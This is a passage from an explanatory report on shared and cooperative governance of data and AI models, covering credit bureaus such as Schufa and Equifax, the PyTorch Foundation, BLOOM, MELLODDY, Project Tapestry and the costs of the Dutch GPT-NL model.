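Swift planned to recruit more banks and then run a second phase on real transactions to test whether the method reduces actual fraud, but it doesn't seem to have published any results from that phase. PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reports that five of Singapore's banks have begun pooling real transaction data to identify scams.

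Swift has had more practical success with a simpler tool. It used patterns in past traffic to improve an existing service that warns banks about unusual payments, tested the change on customers' live traffic, and launched the improved service in 2025 for small and medium-sized institutions. Those members are the least able to build such a model themselves, so the service is a fair example of a cooperative using everyone's data to help its weaker members.

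Even Swift depended on outside firms for the federated trial. Google Cloud, a technology partner, said Rhino Health would build the core platform and the consultancy Capgemini would integrate it into the banks' systems.

### Why lenders share what they know

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli, 1993) explains why banks tell one another who pays on time even though they compete for borrowers. A bank knows its long-time borrowers but knows little about someone who has just moved to town.

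Suppose 100 newcomers each ask a bank for €1,000. Eighty will repay and 20 will pay back nothing, but the bank can't tell which are which. To recover its €100,000 from the 80 who repay, it has to collect €1,250 from each, which is 25% interest before it covers its other costs. Some reliable borrowers will refuse to pay that much. As they drop out, the rate has to rise for those who remain, and the bank may end up lending to nobody. If it could see whether the newcomers had repaid their previous lenders, it could lend to the 80 at a low rate.

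Sharing also costs lenders money. The bank in a borrower's old town knows that she is reliable and can charge her almost 25%, because no other bank can distinguish her from the bad risks. Once it shares her record, competitors will offer her a lower rate. Pagano and Jappelli therefore predicted that lenders would share more where people move often, the market is large and exchanging records is cheap, and less where they fear new competitors. The history of credit bureaus in several countries broadly fitted these predictions. In a later comparison of countries, Pagano and Jappelli also found that banks lent more and faced lower credit risk where lenders shared information, although other differences between the countries could explain part of that.

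Borrowers can gain from this without owning anything. Reliable newcomers get loans, and long-standing customers get better rates. The 20 who would not repay lose access to credit, and so does anyone whose records wrongly suggest they would not repay.

A lender would do best by reading other lenders' records while keeping its own secret. Bureaus prevent this with a reciprocity rule, which lets a lender see only the kind of information it supplies. At Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, banks report both good and bad repayment records and can see both. Many shops and phone companies report only unpaid bills, so they see only the bad records.

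An AI cooperative could use the same rule to stop members from free riding on training data. Hospitals that contributed corrected answers would get the improved model, and the others would get the ordinary one. But a small clinic with few records to offer might need the improved model most. Credit bureaus have a similar weakness, because a new lender has no history to exchange. The cooperative could ask each member for a fair share of its records instead of a fixed number.

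### Banks' bureaus and investors' bureaus

Lenders own some credit bureaus, and investors own others. Lenders that own their bureau needn't worry that it will use their records to overcharge them, but they may want to keep a new competitor out. A bureau owned by investors would rather sell reports to everyone who will pay, including new lenders, landlords and employers. This gives more firms access, but a mistake in someone's record can then keep them from getting a flat as well as a loan.

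Many early American credit bureaus were associations of local merchants who wanted to know which customers paid their bills. Today's three large bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, are publicly traded companies. Before 1970, people in the United States often could not see what a bureau had written about them, and bureaus commonly barred the businesses that bought reports from showing them to the people they described. Merchant-run bureaus had no more reason than the others to open their files, because the merchants wanted frank information.

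Equifax shows how little power people have over an investor-owned bureau that keeps files on them. In 2017 hackers stole its data on roughly 147 million people, and it later agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with federal and state authorities. Most of the victims had not chosen Equifax and couldn't stop dealing with it, because their lenders supplied the records. Competition between bureaus doesn't help them much either, because bureaus compete for lenders' business.

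### Schufa and the people it scores

Schufa keeps records on about 68 million people. Its shareholders are mainly banks, with retailers holding a smaller part. It is a stock corporation, not a cooperative, but its main customers largely control it. Some of its shareholders are cooperative banks or public savings banks, so a member of a cooperative bank has a very distant connection to Schufa's board, much as a credit union depositor has to a jointly owned chatbot company.

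Schufa uses its records to calculate a score that estimates how likely someone is to pay. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in EU court documents, after receiving a poor score for her. She asked Schufa what data it held and how it had reached the result. Schufa told her the score and explained in general terms how scoring works, but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

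EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to an important decision made entirely by a machine. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but then she must usually be able to challenge the decision and have a human review it. If Schufa was right, OQ could not use this protection against anyone, because Schufa hadn't decided anything and the bank that had decided could not explain the score.

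On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected Schufa's argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The ruling leaves room for dispute, because a bank can say it considered the score along with much else. The same day, the court ruled that a bureau may not keep records of a person's release from old debts for longer than the public insolvency register does, which in Germany is six months. Schufa had kept them for three years until it shortened the period earlier in 2023, while the case was in progress.

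A 2025 ruling strengthened the right to an explanation. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit information firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court decided that she was entitled to an understandable account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

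In 2025 Schufa set out plans for a simpler score that uses twelve criteria, with points that people can add up themselves. A borrower could see, for example, how many points she loses by applying for several loans in a year, but she still could not vote on whether that criterion belongs in the score. The rulings may not be the only cause of this change, since Schufa has its own reasons to be more open, including its poor reputation in Germany.

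Borrowers have no votes in Schufa, so they would not lose any if the banks sold it to a private investor. They might be treated worse if the new owner sold their data more widely, or slightly better if it wanted them as paying customers. Their legal rights would be the same either way. The banks would have more to lose, since they could face higher prices for records they had supplied.

### Mistakes in American credit reports

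In December 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Congress the largest careful study of errors in US credit reports. Its researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from all three large bureaus and dispute anything that looked wrong. The study is old, so error rates may have changed, but it tracked how the disputes affected people's scores.

| Outcome for at least one of a person's three reports | Share of people |
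|---|---|
| The person found a possible error that could affect their credit | 26% |
| A bureau changed the report after a dispute | 21% |
| The change altered the credit score | 13% |
| The change moved the person into a better risk category | 5% |

One person in twenty was at risk of paying more for a loan because of a mistake in their credit report. But a 2011 study funded by the credit reporting industry found that fewer than 1% of reports contained an error whose correction raised the score by 25 points or more. The figure is lower partly because the study counted reports rather than people, and each person has three. A lender with thousands of customers can tolerate a few errors that are disastrous for the people affected.

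The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives Americans a way to correct such mistakes. Bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible. A lender that turns someone down because of a report must say so and name the bureau. The person can see the report and dispute it for free, and the bureau must investigate, normally within 30 days, and remove anything it can't verify. Congress added a right to free yearly reports in 2003.

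The procedure helps, but it doesn't settle every dispute. In 2015 the FTC went back to 121 people from its study whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Nearly 70% still believed at least some of the disputed information was wrong. Some were probably mistaken, but a bureau often checks a dispute by asking the lender that supplied the information, and the lender may just repeat it.

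The right to sue has limits too. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer refused to sell it to him because TransUnion had reported that he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of warning in their files. In 2021 the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for the false warning, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business during the period in question.

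American law gives people these rights against investor-owned bureaus, and European law gives them similar rights against a lender-owned one. The evidence from Swift is mostly similar. Member ownership has served banks well in security and cost sharing, but rivals and payers have needed regulators, courts or a parliament to protect their interests. This comparison may be unfair to cooperatives, because no credit bureau has tried giving board seats to the people it scores. Borrowers on Schufa's board might have released the details of the score without waiting for a judge. But they would be a minority unless the banks gave up control, and a woman with one wrong entry in her file would still need a way to get it corrected before the next board election.

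An AI cooperative could write such rights into its rules from the start. A hospital could tell patients when the model had influenced a decision, explain how, and have a doctor review any case that a patient disputes. Correcting a model's mistake may be harder than correcting a credit bureau's. TransUnion can delete a false warning from one man's file. But if a model has learned from thousands of records to underestimate pain in a certain kind of patient, the hospitals may have to retrain it, because there is no single entry to delete.

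## Do open-source and research consortia share control?

Hospitals or banks that want a common model could set up a foundation instead of a cooperative, like the one that oversees PyTorch, free software for building and training AI models. Meta released PyTorch in 2016 and in September 2022 handed it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. A company that dislikes PyTorch's direction can copy the code and develop its own version without asking anyone, whereas La Poste needed the banks' permission to use Swift because it had no network of its own.

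### Paid seats and earned seats

Companies pay for seats on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board, which approves the budget. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, whose charter the foundation last amended on 1 January 2026, sets these terms:

| Tier | Annual fee | Board seats | Who picks the representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at least two years | One each | The member |
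| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members | The board, from the members' nominees |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | One for every ten members, up to three | The board, from the members' nominees |
| Associate (non-profits) | Free | One in total, if the board wants it | The board, from the members' nominees |

Gold and Silver members have less influence than the rule of one vote per seat suggests. Three Gold members together pay $450,000 a year for one seat, and the board chooses which of their nominees fills it. A Platinum member pays $350,000 and appoints whomever it likes.

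A company owned by credit unions, with fewer than 50 staff, could join for $10,000 a year, half of which pays for the Linux Foundation membership that every member needs. The credit unions themselves would gain no rights, because an association's membership covers its employees but not its members, unless the board agrees otherwise.

The maintainers, rather than the board, control the code, its licence and the rules about who may contribute. Maintainers are developers who approve changes to the code and who earn the position through their contributions. PyTorch's governance rules reserve these roles for individuals, who keep them when they change employer, so that no company can "buy their way into" technical decisions. The board can still remove the lead maintainer if four-fifths of its members agree.

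The Linux Foundation holds the PyTorch name, so a company that copies PyTorch can sell its version but can't call it PyTorch. The foundation also has the final say over how the board spends its money, and even a unanimous board needs the foundation's approval to amend the charter. Everyone else's power comes from the licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code and requires little more than that copies keep the copyright notice.

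Under the charter, the board also may not exclude applicants for unreasonable or discriminatory reasons, and members must welcome competitors. Rules like these would have helped La Poste.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, gives its sponsors more technical power. It looks after standards for AI agents, including the Model Context Protocol, which lets models use outside tools and data. According to its *Members* page, Platinum membership costs $350,000 and Gold costs $200,000, but all eight Platinum places are taken. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member, so seats depend on payment rather than contribution, and new sponsors can't buy a guaranteed one. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings. David Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, chairs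 the foundation's board, where Gold members had one representative when he wrote.

### Who does the work

Meta's employees made 84% of the changes to PyTorch before the foundation took over, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024). Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, put Meta's share at more than 70% from April 2020 to September 2023, which includes the foundation's first year. Meta employed only about a third of the 4,138 people who contributed in that time, so a project can have many contributors even when one company does most of the work.

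It is harder to tell who employs the people in charge now. The list of maintainers that PyTorch (2026) published in June gives their names but not their employers. Some employers are easy to guess. For example, one maintainer of the code for AMD's chips has a username ending in "amd". An outsider would have to look up each maintainer to find out how many work for Meta.

The project also needs machines to test PyTorch automatically on many kinds of hardware. The PyTorch Foundation says it couldn't sustain this testing without help from its members and partners, and it names Meta, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A group that copied PyTorch would get the code free but would have to find its own machines and engineers to keep it working on new chips.

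Meta's handover of PyTorch in 2022 tests whether control matters when anyone could already copy the code. The handover changed who could decide the project's future but left the licence the same, so outside companies gained no new rights to use the code. Yue and Nagle found that participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, while Meta's rose at first and then dropped sharply. The outside increase came from chip makers. Companies that used PyTorch to build applications or provide cloud services contributed no more than before.

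Chip makers had more to fear from Meta. A chip maker could spend a year making PyTorch run well on its new chip, and Meta could then change the software in a way that spoiled this work. Making a copy of PyTorch wouldn't solve the problem, because the chip maker's customers would still be using the original. Economists call this danger hold-up. It discourages firms from investing in something another firm controls, and shared governance reduces it.

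The evidence comes from one project. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the foundation had no role in the study. But the announcement surprised outsiders, which makes it less likely that they had already changed their plans for other reasons. A hospital that has built its work around one version of a shared model resembles the chip maker in some ways.

### What the word "open" can hide

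Critics call it "openwashing" when a company advertises its AI as open but keeps control of what matters. Garrido-Merchán lists it among the main threats to shared AI and credits the analysis to David Widder and his colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even truly free software can strengthen its sponsor. Developers learn the sponsor's tools, improve them without pay and build products that fit its systems. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said publicly that Meta benefits from outsiders' improvements to PyTorch.

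The charge is strongest against open-weight models. Anthony Annunziata of IBM and the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, also complains in *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* that developers who publish a model's parameters typically hide the training data and methods, so the model isn't truly open. Some developers also attach conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models required the largest technology companies to ask for permission, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected to Meta calling the models open source.

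Outsiders also do less of the work on open models than on open-source software. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which outside developers made 56.7% of the changes even to company-owned software projects. Its own analysis found that direct contributions to open models were much more concentrated inside the leading organisations, though discussion of those models was far more open to outsiders.

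The foundations reply that they exist to prevent this kind of control. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) promised that a diverse board would make decisions "in a transparent and open manner." Individuals can contribute to PyTorch without paying for membership. Nalley argues that neutral ownership of the Model Context Protocol let OpenAI and Anthropic, which are fierce competitors, develop a common way for AI tools to show dashboards and forms inside a chat. They launched it in January 2026, and both ChatGPT and Claude now support it.

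Open-source consortia share control of the code well, because anyone can inspect it and the board can't close it. They share control of money and strategy less convincingly. The PyTorch board meets in private unless a majority decides otherwise. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the nine organisations on its first board, all technology companies, including Meta, Google Cloud, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A bank or hospital could use everything the project produced but had no representative on that board when it set the budget.

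### Copying code and copying a model

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that gets worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Open-source licences make exit unusually easy because those who leave can take the product with them.

The threat of copying the software and developing it separately can work even on a company whose users have no vote. In March 2024, Redis put new restrictions on its popular database software. Within about a week, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle and others backed a copy of the last open-source version, named Valkey, at the Linux Foundation. Redis brought back an open-source licence the following year.

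A copy of a program works as well as the original, and its new owners can improve it in small steps. If they find a fault in the part that saves files, they can fix that part without changing the rest. They can also copy later improvements from the original as long as its licence allows.

A copied model works as well as the original at first, but it is harder to keep up to date. Its knowledge and abilities are spread across billions of parameters, so nobody can add a year of medical research by editing the file directly. Members can make limited changes by fine-tuning the model or giving it documents to look up. A large improvement usually requires a new base model, which means finding data and paying for computing power. If the original developer releases a better model, members have to repeat the fine-tuning and tests to use it. If the developer keeps its next model private, the members'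 model gradually falls behind.

The right to copy a model protects a hospital from losing its current version, and a vote gives it some influence over the next one. A copy may be enough for a hospital that only fears a sudden withdrawal or a price rise. A hospital that wants the next version to handle children's doses better would have to persuade whoever trains it.

A group of users would also find it hard to offer both rights to everyone. If any hospital can copy the finished model for free, few will want to pay to make it. PyTorch's sponsors can give their work away because they earn money from chips, cloud services or advertising. A hospital cooperative has no such business, so it would probably have to keep the model for members, as READ-COOP does, or find a public grant.

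### Why nobody kept BLOOM current

BigScience was a year-long research project coordinated by the company Hugging Face. More than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries joined, and they used a grant to train a language model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Volunteers divided the decisions among working groups on subjects such as data, ethics and model design. In July 2022 the project released BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters and supported 46 human languages. Anyone could download it under a licence that banned certain harmful uses.

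BLOOM soon fell behind. About two weeks after its training began, DeepMind researchers published evidence that large models needed far more text than most developers were using. By their rule, a model of BLOOM's size should have been trained on roughly ten times as much text as BLOOM was. A company could start again with a better plan, but BigScience had a fixed amount of time on the supercomputer. It was also a temporary workshop, so it had no members who owed fees for a successor and no permanent staff to train one. Many participants moved on to other projects.

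Everyone kept the right to copy BLOOM, but that right came with no funding for BLOOM 2. Antoine Bosselut, who works on the Swiss model Apertus, drew a similar lesson at a planning meeting in Paris in May 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, he advised participants to build data and testing systems that would support a second and third model as well as the first.

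### Drug companies that trained together

Rival companies may be more willing to pay for a shared model if outsiders can't use it. Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, tried this between 2019 and 2022 in MELLODDY, an €18.4 million project partly funded by the European Union. Each company had decades of laboratory results on which molecules affect which proteins, and none wanted competitors to see them. Together, these records covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements.

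The ten companies used a form of federated learning that kept part of every model private. They all trained a common "trunk", which learned general patterns in how a molecule's structure affects its behaviour. Each company also trained its own "head" on top of the trunk to predict the results of its own tests. The companies combined their changes to the trunk in a way that hid each one's contribution. They never shared the heads, which could have revealed what diseases they were working on.

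All ten companies got better models than they could train alone, but the gains were small. By the project's own figures, the models were about 4% better at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and about 2% better at estimating how active a molecule was. The range of molecules for which they could make confident predictions grew by about 10%. Extra data helped less as the total increased. The models improved most at predicting safety and how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Rivals can also cooperate more comfortably on these subjects, since a company gains little when another's drug proves toxic.

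A 4% improvement could still be worth the money to a company that spends billions on research, because it might prevent a few expensive failures. But thirty hospitals should not expect their pooled records to transform a chatbot, since MELLODDY had an enormous amount of well-organised data on a narrow problem and still gained only a few per cent. Each company could use the shared trunk with its own head, and nobody outside the project received a finished model.

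A newer project involves OpenFold3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins and how drug molecules attach to them. Academic and industrial researchers developed the public version, which anyone may use, even commercially. Drug companies hold thousands of unpublished protein structures, and AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson agreed through the AI Structural Biology Network to fine-tune OpenFold3 on such structures without pooling them. Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined in October 2025. The companies keep their structures behind their own security systems, and Apheris, a German software firm, supplies the platform that connects them.

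By then, the network had announced its members and plans but no measured improvement. It intends the new version for participating companies, so the academics whose published work made OpenFold3 possible won't be able to use it. Patients might benefit from better drugs but have no say in which diseases the companies study with it. In both projects, companies share control with other companies that bring valuable data, which leaves out small clinics and patients' groups.

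### Project Tapestry

The Paris meeting was part of a much more ambitious project, announced by the AI Alliance in April 2026, to train a general base model across many countries and organisations. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who advises the project, says the problem with today's open-weight models is that most of the world downloads them but almost no one shapes how they are made.

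Participants would train a common base model much as in federated averaging, except that the project would review each participant's changes before combining them. Each participant could also make its own version, such as one for Indian languages or for hospitals, and would own that version outright. Some participants may also contribute data directly.

The organisers want to prevent what they call capture. Christopher Nguyễn, one of them, said at the workshop that participants shouldn't have "things yanked" from them "because somebody changed their business model". The design protects participants by letting each keep its own data, computers and copy of the model. Dean Wampler, who helps lead work on the architecture, also discussed letting reviewers reject a participant's changes or reverse them later, as maintainers do with software. Reversing a change is harder with a model because other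 participants may already have trained on top of it.

None of this settles who decides what goes into the base. The AI Alliance's non-profit arm hosts the project, and several of the people leading it, including Wampler and Annunziata, also work for IBM. India's BharatGen has promised to anchor the project and help lead its training. At the time of the workshop, the organisers had not yet worked out the project's governance, funding and legal form, and the Alliance scheduled first versions of these for the autumn. A working group is meant to turn principles such as preventing capture into procedures. Until it does, a participant can't compare its influence with a vote in a cooperative.

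The project has delivered a small demonstration. On 1 September 2026 the AI Alliance reported that BharatGen and Monash University in Australia, with further sites in Sydney and Virginia, had trained models together without moving their data. When the researchers halved how often the sites combined their parameters but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had faster equipment than the Australian one, so it finished its data first. It took in only a couple of updates from its partner and therefore learned little from it.

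In another experiment, researchers trained a model further on text from a particular culture. Its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour stayed much the same when people used it for open-ended tasks. The three credit unions with the hardship rule could be misled in the same way if they tested their assistant by asking whether struggling borrowers should hear about relief first. The assistant might answer yes but still offer those borrowers a loan before mentioning relief.

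The AI Alliance claimed at the launch that "the science is ready" and that only coordination remained. These results suggest that some scientific problems also remain, although the Alliance deserves credit for publishing them. It plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt one that could compete with the best in summer 2027 or later, if it can find enough computing power, data and money. Until then, the Alliance expects to start with somebody else's open-weight model, according to the project's technical website, *Project Tapestry*. A university that joins now can help write the rules, but it should find out who may reject its updates before it spends much on producing them.

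## Can a cooperative afford a model worth using?

The three credit unions with the hardship rule could train their own base model, fine-tune a published one, or run a published one as it is. Training a base model costs by far the most. The best available guide to what that would cost is GPT-NL, a public project in the Netherlands that has trained a language model from scratch on a modest budget and explained much of how it did so.

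### GPT-NL

TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, launched GPT-NL at the end of 2023 with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The government gave the three developers €13.5 million. GPT-NL itself isn't a cooperative.

The GPT-NL team wanted a model trained only on text it had a right to use, so it couldn't start from an existing model whose training data came from unclear sources. As van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues point out in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), training takes billions or trillions of tokens, and collecting that much lawfully is hard, especially in languages other than English. In July 2025, Dutch news publishers agreed to supply archives from more than 30 titles. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), these archives contain over 20 billion tokens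 and should double the amount of high-quality Dutch text available for training.

The publishers agreed to wait for their money until TNO releases the model. Professional users will then pay a licence fee, part of which will go to the publishers, according to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). The €13.5 million therefore leaves out some of the cost of the data. A cooperative could offer publishers the same deal, but it would have to convince them that enough customers will pay.

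The GPT-NL team first planned to let suppliers of text leave whenever they liked, but dropped the idea because it can't retrain the model for every departure. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes two alternatives. The team can try to keep the departing supplier's text out of the model's answers, or it can keep paying the supplier until the next version comes out.

Suppliers of text can also join a content board. The Dutch national library, KB, has been on it since 2024 and has a say in GPT-NL's future in return for old, copyright-free Dutch texts. A town council that only uses the model does not get a seat this way.

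Five trials of GPT-NL began in February 2026. The interior ministry pays for three, which test the model in Gem, a chatbot for local councils, in a tool that helps officials write clear letters, and in an assistant that answers questions from government websites. The forensic institute is fine-tuning the model to classify evidence, and TNO is trying it on confidential work. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that customers pay for staff time and a licence during a trial of three to six months, and that the team hoped to have ten participants by spring. When KB began a trial in June, the only other partners it named were the ministry and two of the model's builders, TNO and the forensic institute.

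The developers set a low target for quality, which was for GPT-NL to match at least GPT-3, from 2020, or the smallest Llama 2 model, from 2023. TNO reports that it already summarises text better than models of GPT-3's generation, and according to slides from March (GPT-NL, 2026), early versions also beat OLMo 2 at this. It is weaker at simplifying text, perhaps because of its training examples. According to the slides, the people hired to write examples of simplification did not do it well. The partners do not seem to have published any results from the trials. The most useful results will be those from the letter-writing tool and the government assistant, because both trials compare GPT-NL with the commercial model that officials use now.

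TNO's own staff use Microsoft's Copilot by default and turn to other tools only when the work is too sensitive for it. UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits, dropped an assistant from the French company Mistral in 2026 and continued its Copilot trial (Monterie, 2026, *UWV kan door met Microsoft Copilot, na stopzetten Mistral*). If public bodies that say they want independence choose Copilot for everyday work, a cooperative can't count on its members' loyalty.

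### What the three routes cost

Computing was a small part of GPT-NL's cost. According to the March slides, training made three passes through the text, each using 88 NVIDIA H100 chips for about a month and a half, or roughly 290,000 chip-hours in total. If an H100 rents for €3 an hour, the training run cost about €0.9 million, less than 7% of the budget. Fine-tuning used 32 chips for about 12 hours, or around €1,150 at the same price.

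Staff cost much more. About 25 people at several organisations work on GPT-NL. If all were full-time and each cost €120,000 a year, the team would cost €3 million a year.

The table uses these two prices to give a rough yearly budget for each route. The staff and chip-hours in the training column come from GPT-NL. The other staff numbers and the amounts for outside testing and security are guesses. The second and third columns assume a leading open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. One copy of such a model needs around sixteen H100s, while GPT-NL, with 26 billion parameters, fits on one.

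| Yearly cost | Train a base model | Fine-tune an open-weight model | Run an open-weight model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | €3,000,000 (25 people) | €960,000 (8 people) | €480,000 (4 people) |
| Computing for training | €900,000 | €60,000 | None |
| Chips to answer members | €100,000 | €420,000 | €420,000 |
| Outside testing and security | €500,000 | €250,000 | €100,000 |
| Total | €4,500,000 | €1,690,000 | €1,000,000 |
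| Each of 40 members | €112,500 | €42,250 | €25,000 |
| Each of 4,000 members | €1,125 | €423 | €250 |

The €60,000 for fine-tuning covers five runs, each costing ten times as much as GPT-NL's because the model is much bigger. That is still little compared with the salaries of the people who write the examples, test the answers, keep the servers secure and deal with members. The totals for the two cheaper routes are of the same order as the $1.16 million a year that AI Studio estimates one credit union could spend pursuing AI on its own.

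Some of these figures are optimistic. Sixteen chips hold one copy of the model, so the service stops if a server fails, and a spare copy would cost another €420,000. The last row is also accurate only if 4,000 small members send no more requests in total than 40 large ones. Members in one country tend to be busy at the same hours, so they can't save much by using one another's idle chips.

Suppose three credit unions share an assistant that handles a million conversations a year, each 2,000 tokens long. That is 2 billion tokens, and a company hosting the same open-weight model at €2 per million tokens would charge them €4,000. Renting sixteen chips of their own would be cheaper only if they used more than about 210 billion tokens a year. A small cooperative should therefore buy its computing by the token unless its members' records are too sensitive to send to a host.

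One person can fine-tune a model for far less than the table suggests. Jantine Doornbos, a software developer in Groningen, created the Dutch assistant Loes, and 12,000 people soon started using it, according to GIC's *Groningse ontwikkelt eerste volledig Nederlandse AI-assistent*. Loes is built on open base models adapted with public data and Dutch conversations, some of them written by other AI models, according to its website, *Maak kennis met Loes*. The site has also carried a notice that answers may be slow because Loes is busy, which is tolerable for a free chatbot but not on a hospital ward.

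SURF has also looked into the third route. Hankel's *From GPT-NL to WiLLMa to Dealing with AI(-Act)* describes a hub that would run open-source models on local machines for SURF's members, along with models that universities in Rotterdam, Leiden and Groningen had trained. Schneider proposes something similar for American universities, and SURF already has the members and the supercomputer.

### Paying again every year

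A cost of €13.5 million looks low if enough members share it. Forty members would pay €337,500 each, and 4,000 would pay €3,375 each. But that buys only one model and doesn't cover running or renewing it. Doing both for four years, at the table's €4.5 million a year, would raise the total to €31.5 million, or €787,500 each for 40 members and €7,875 each for 4,000.

GPT-NL has reached this point. Saskia Lensink, its product manager, says in the progress report that many people only realised later that a first version doesn't finish the job. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advises the project, thinks the Netherlands is good at finding money to start things and much worse at finding money to continue them. BigScience ran out of money and people at the same stage, after releasing BLOOM.

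A bigger budget doesn't remove the problem. Switzerland's Apertus was well behind the best models when it came out in September 2025. It has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, around eight times as many as GPT-NL. The training took roughly six million chip-hours on a public supercomputer, worth some €18 million at €3 per chip-hour. As Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes, the Swiss consortium released everything, including the data and the training code, whereas GPT-NL's parameters are available only on request and under a licence.

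A cooperative that fine-tunes free models can let their developers pay for most of the work of keeping its own model up to date, so the value of its model depends heavily on how good the free ones are.

### How far behind are the free models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

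A lag of about three months is short by past standards. SemiAnalysis gives Llama 2, the leading open-weight model of 2023, a combined score of 39.9 on a set of tests where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and no open-weight model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024.

By other measures, open models are further behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months and says the gap in ability is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The models' training data may have included the public questions, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag a hospital would see with its own patients. This is another reason for a cooperative to write its own tests and keep them secret.

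The lag also grows while a model is in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. A cooperative's model would age in the same way. The table assumes that a new open-weight model is always three months behind and that the cooperative can adopt it at once:

| How often the cooperative changes its base model | Lag just after a change | Lag just before the next | Average lag |
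|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Every year | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Every two years | 3 months | 27 months | 15 months |

A cooperative that changes its model once a year falls further behind because of that delay than because of the gap between open and closed models. A vendor's customers also fall behind if they test each new version before using it. A hospital that needs six months for safety tests will be using an old model whoever made it, though an open-weight model will be three months further behind.

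### What a lag costs

An archive that transcribes 18th-century court records loses almost nothing by waiting, because the work isn't urgent. The credit unions also lose little, because their assistant can follow the hardship rule without the best model. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that the difference shows on longer ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation, and a lot of office work in banks and universities is repetitive.

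Delay is more serious when a better model would prevent harm. Suppose a hospital uses AI to check 200,000 cases a year, and a newer model would catch one more dangerous mistake per thousand cases. In a three-month delay, the hospital would miss 50 dangerous mistakes that the newer model would have caught. The hospital should test whether the newer model is better at this task, since a higher score on a general index may come from gains in mathematics or programming.

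Law firms and traders have a different problem because they compete with people who may be using the newest model. If a lawyer's opponent finds the decisive precedent first, it doesn't help that the lawyer's own model was fairly priced and, until recently, the best available.

Security is probably the worst area to be behind in. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A bank's attackers may have access to the newest closed models, so the bank should have access too. The members of a cooperative can rent a vendor's model for security and use their own for everything else.

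### Specialised models against newer general ones

Members might hope that a model trained for their profession would beat a general one, even a newer one. The best-known attempt is BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that the financial data company Bloomberg described in March 2023. About half of its training text came from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected over decades, and few cooperatives will ever own a better collection.

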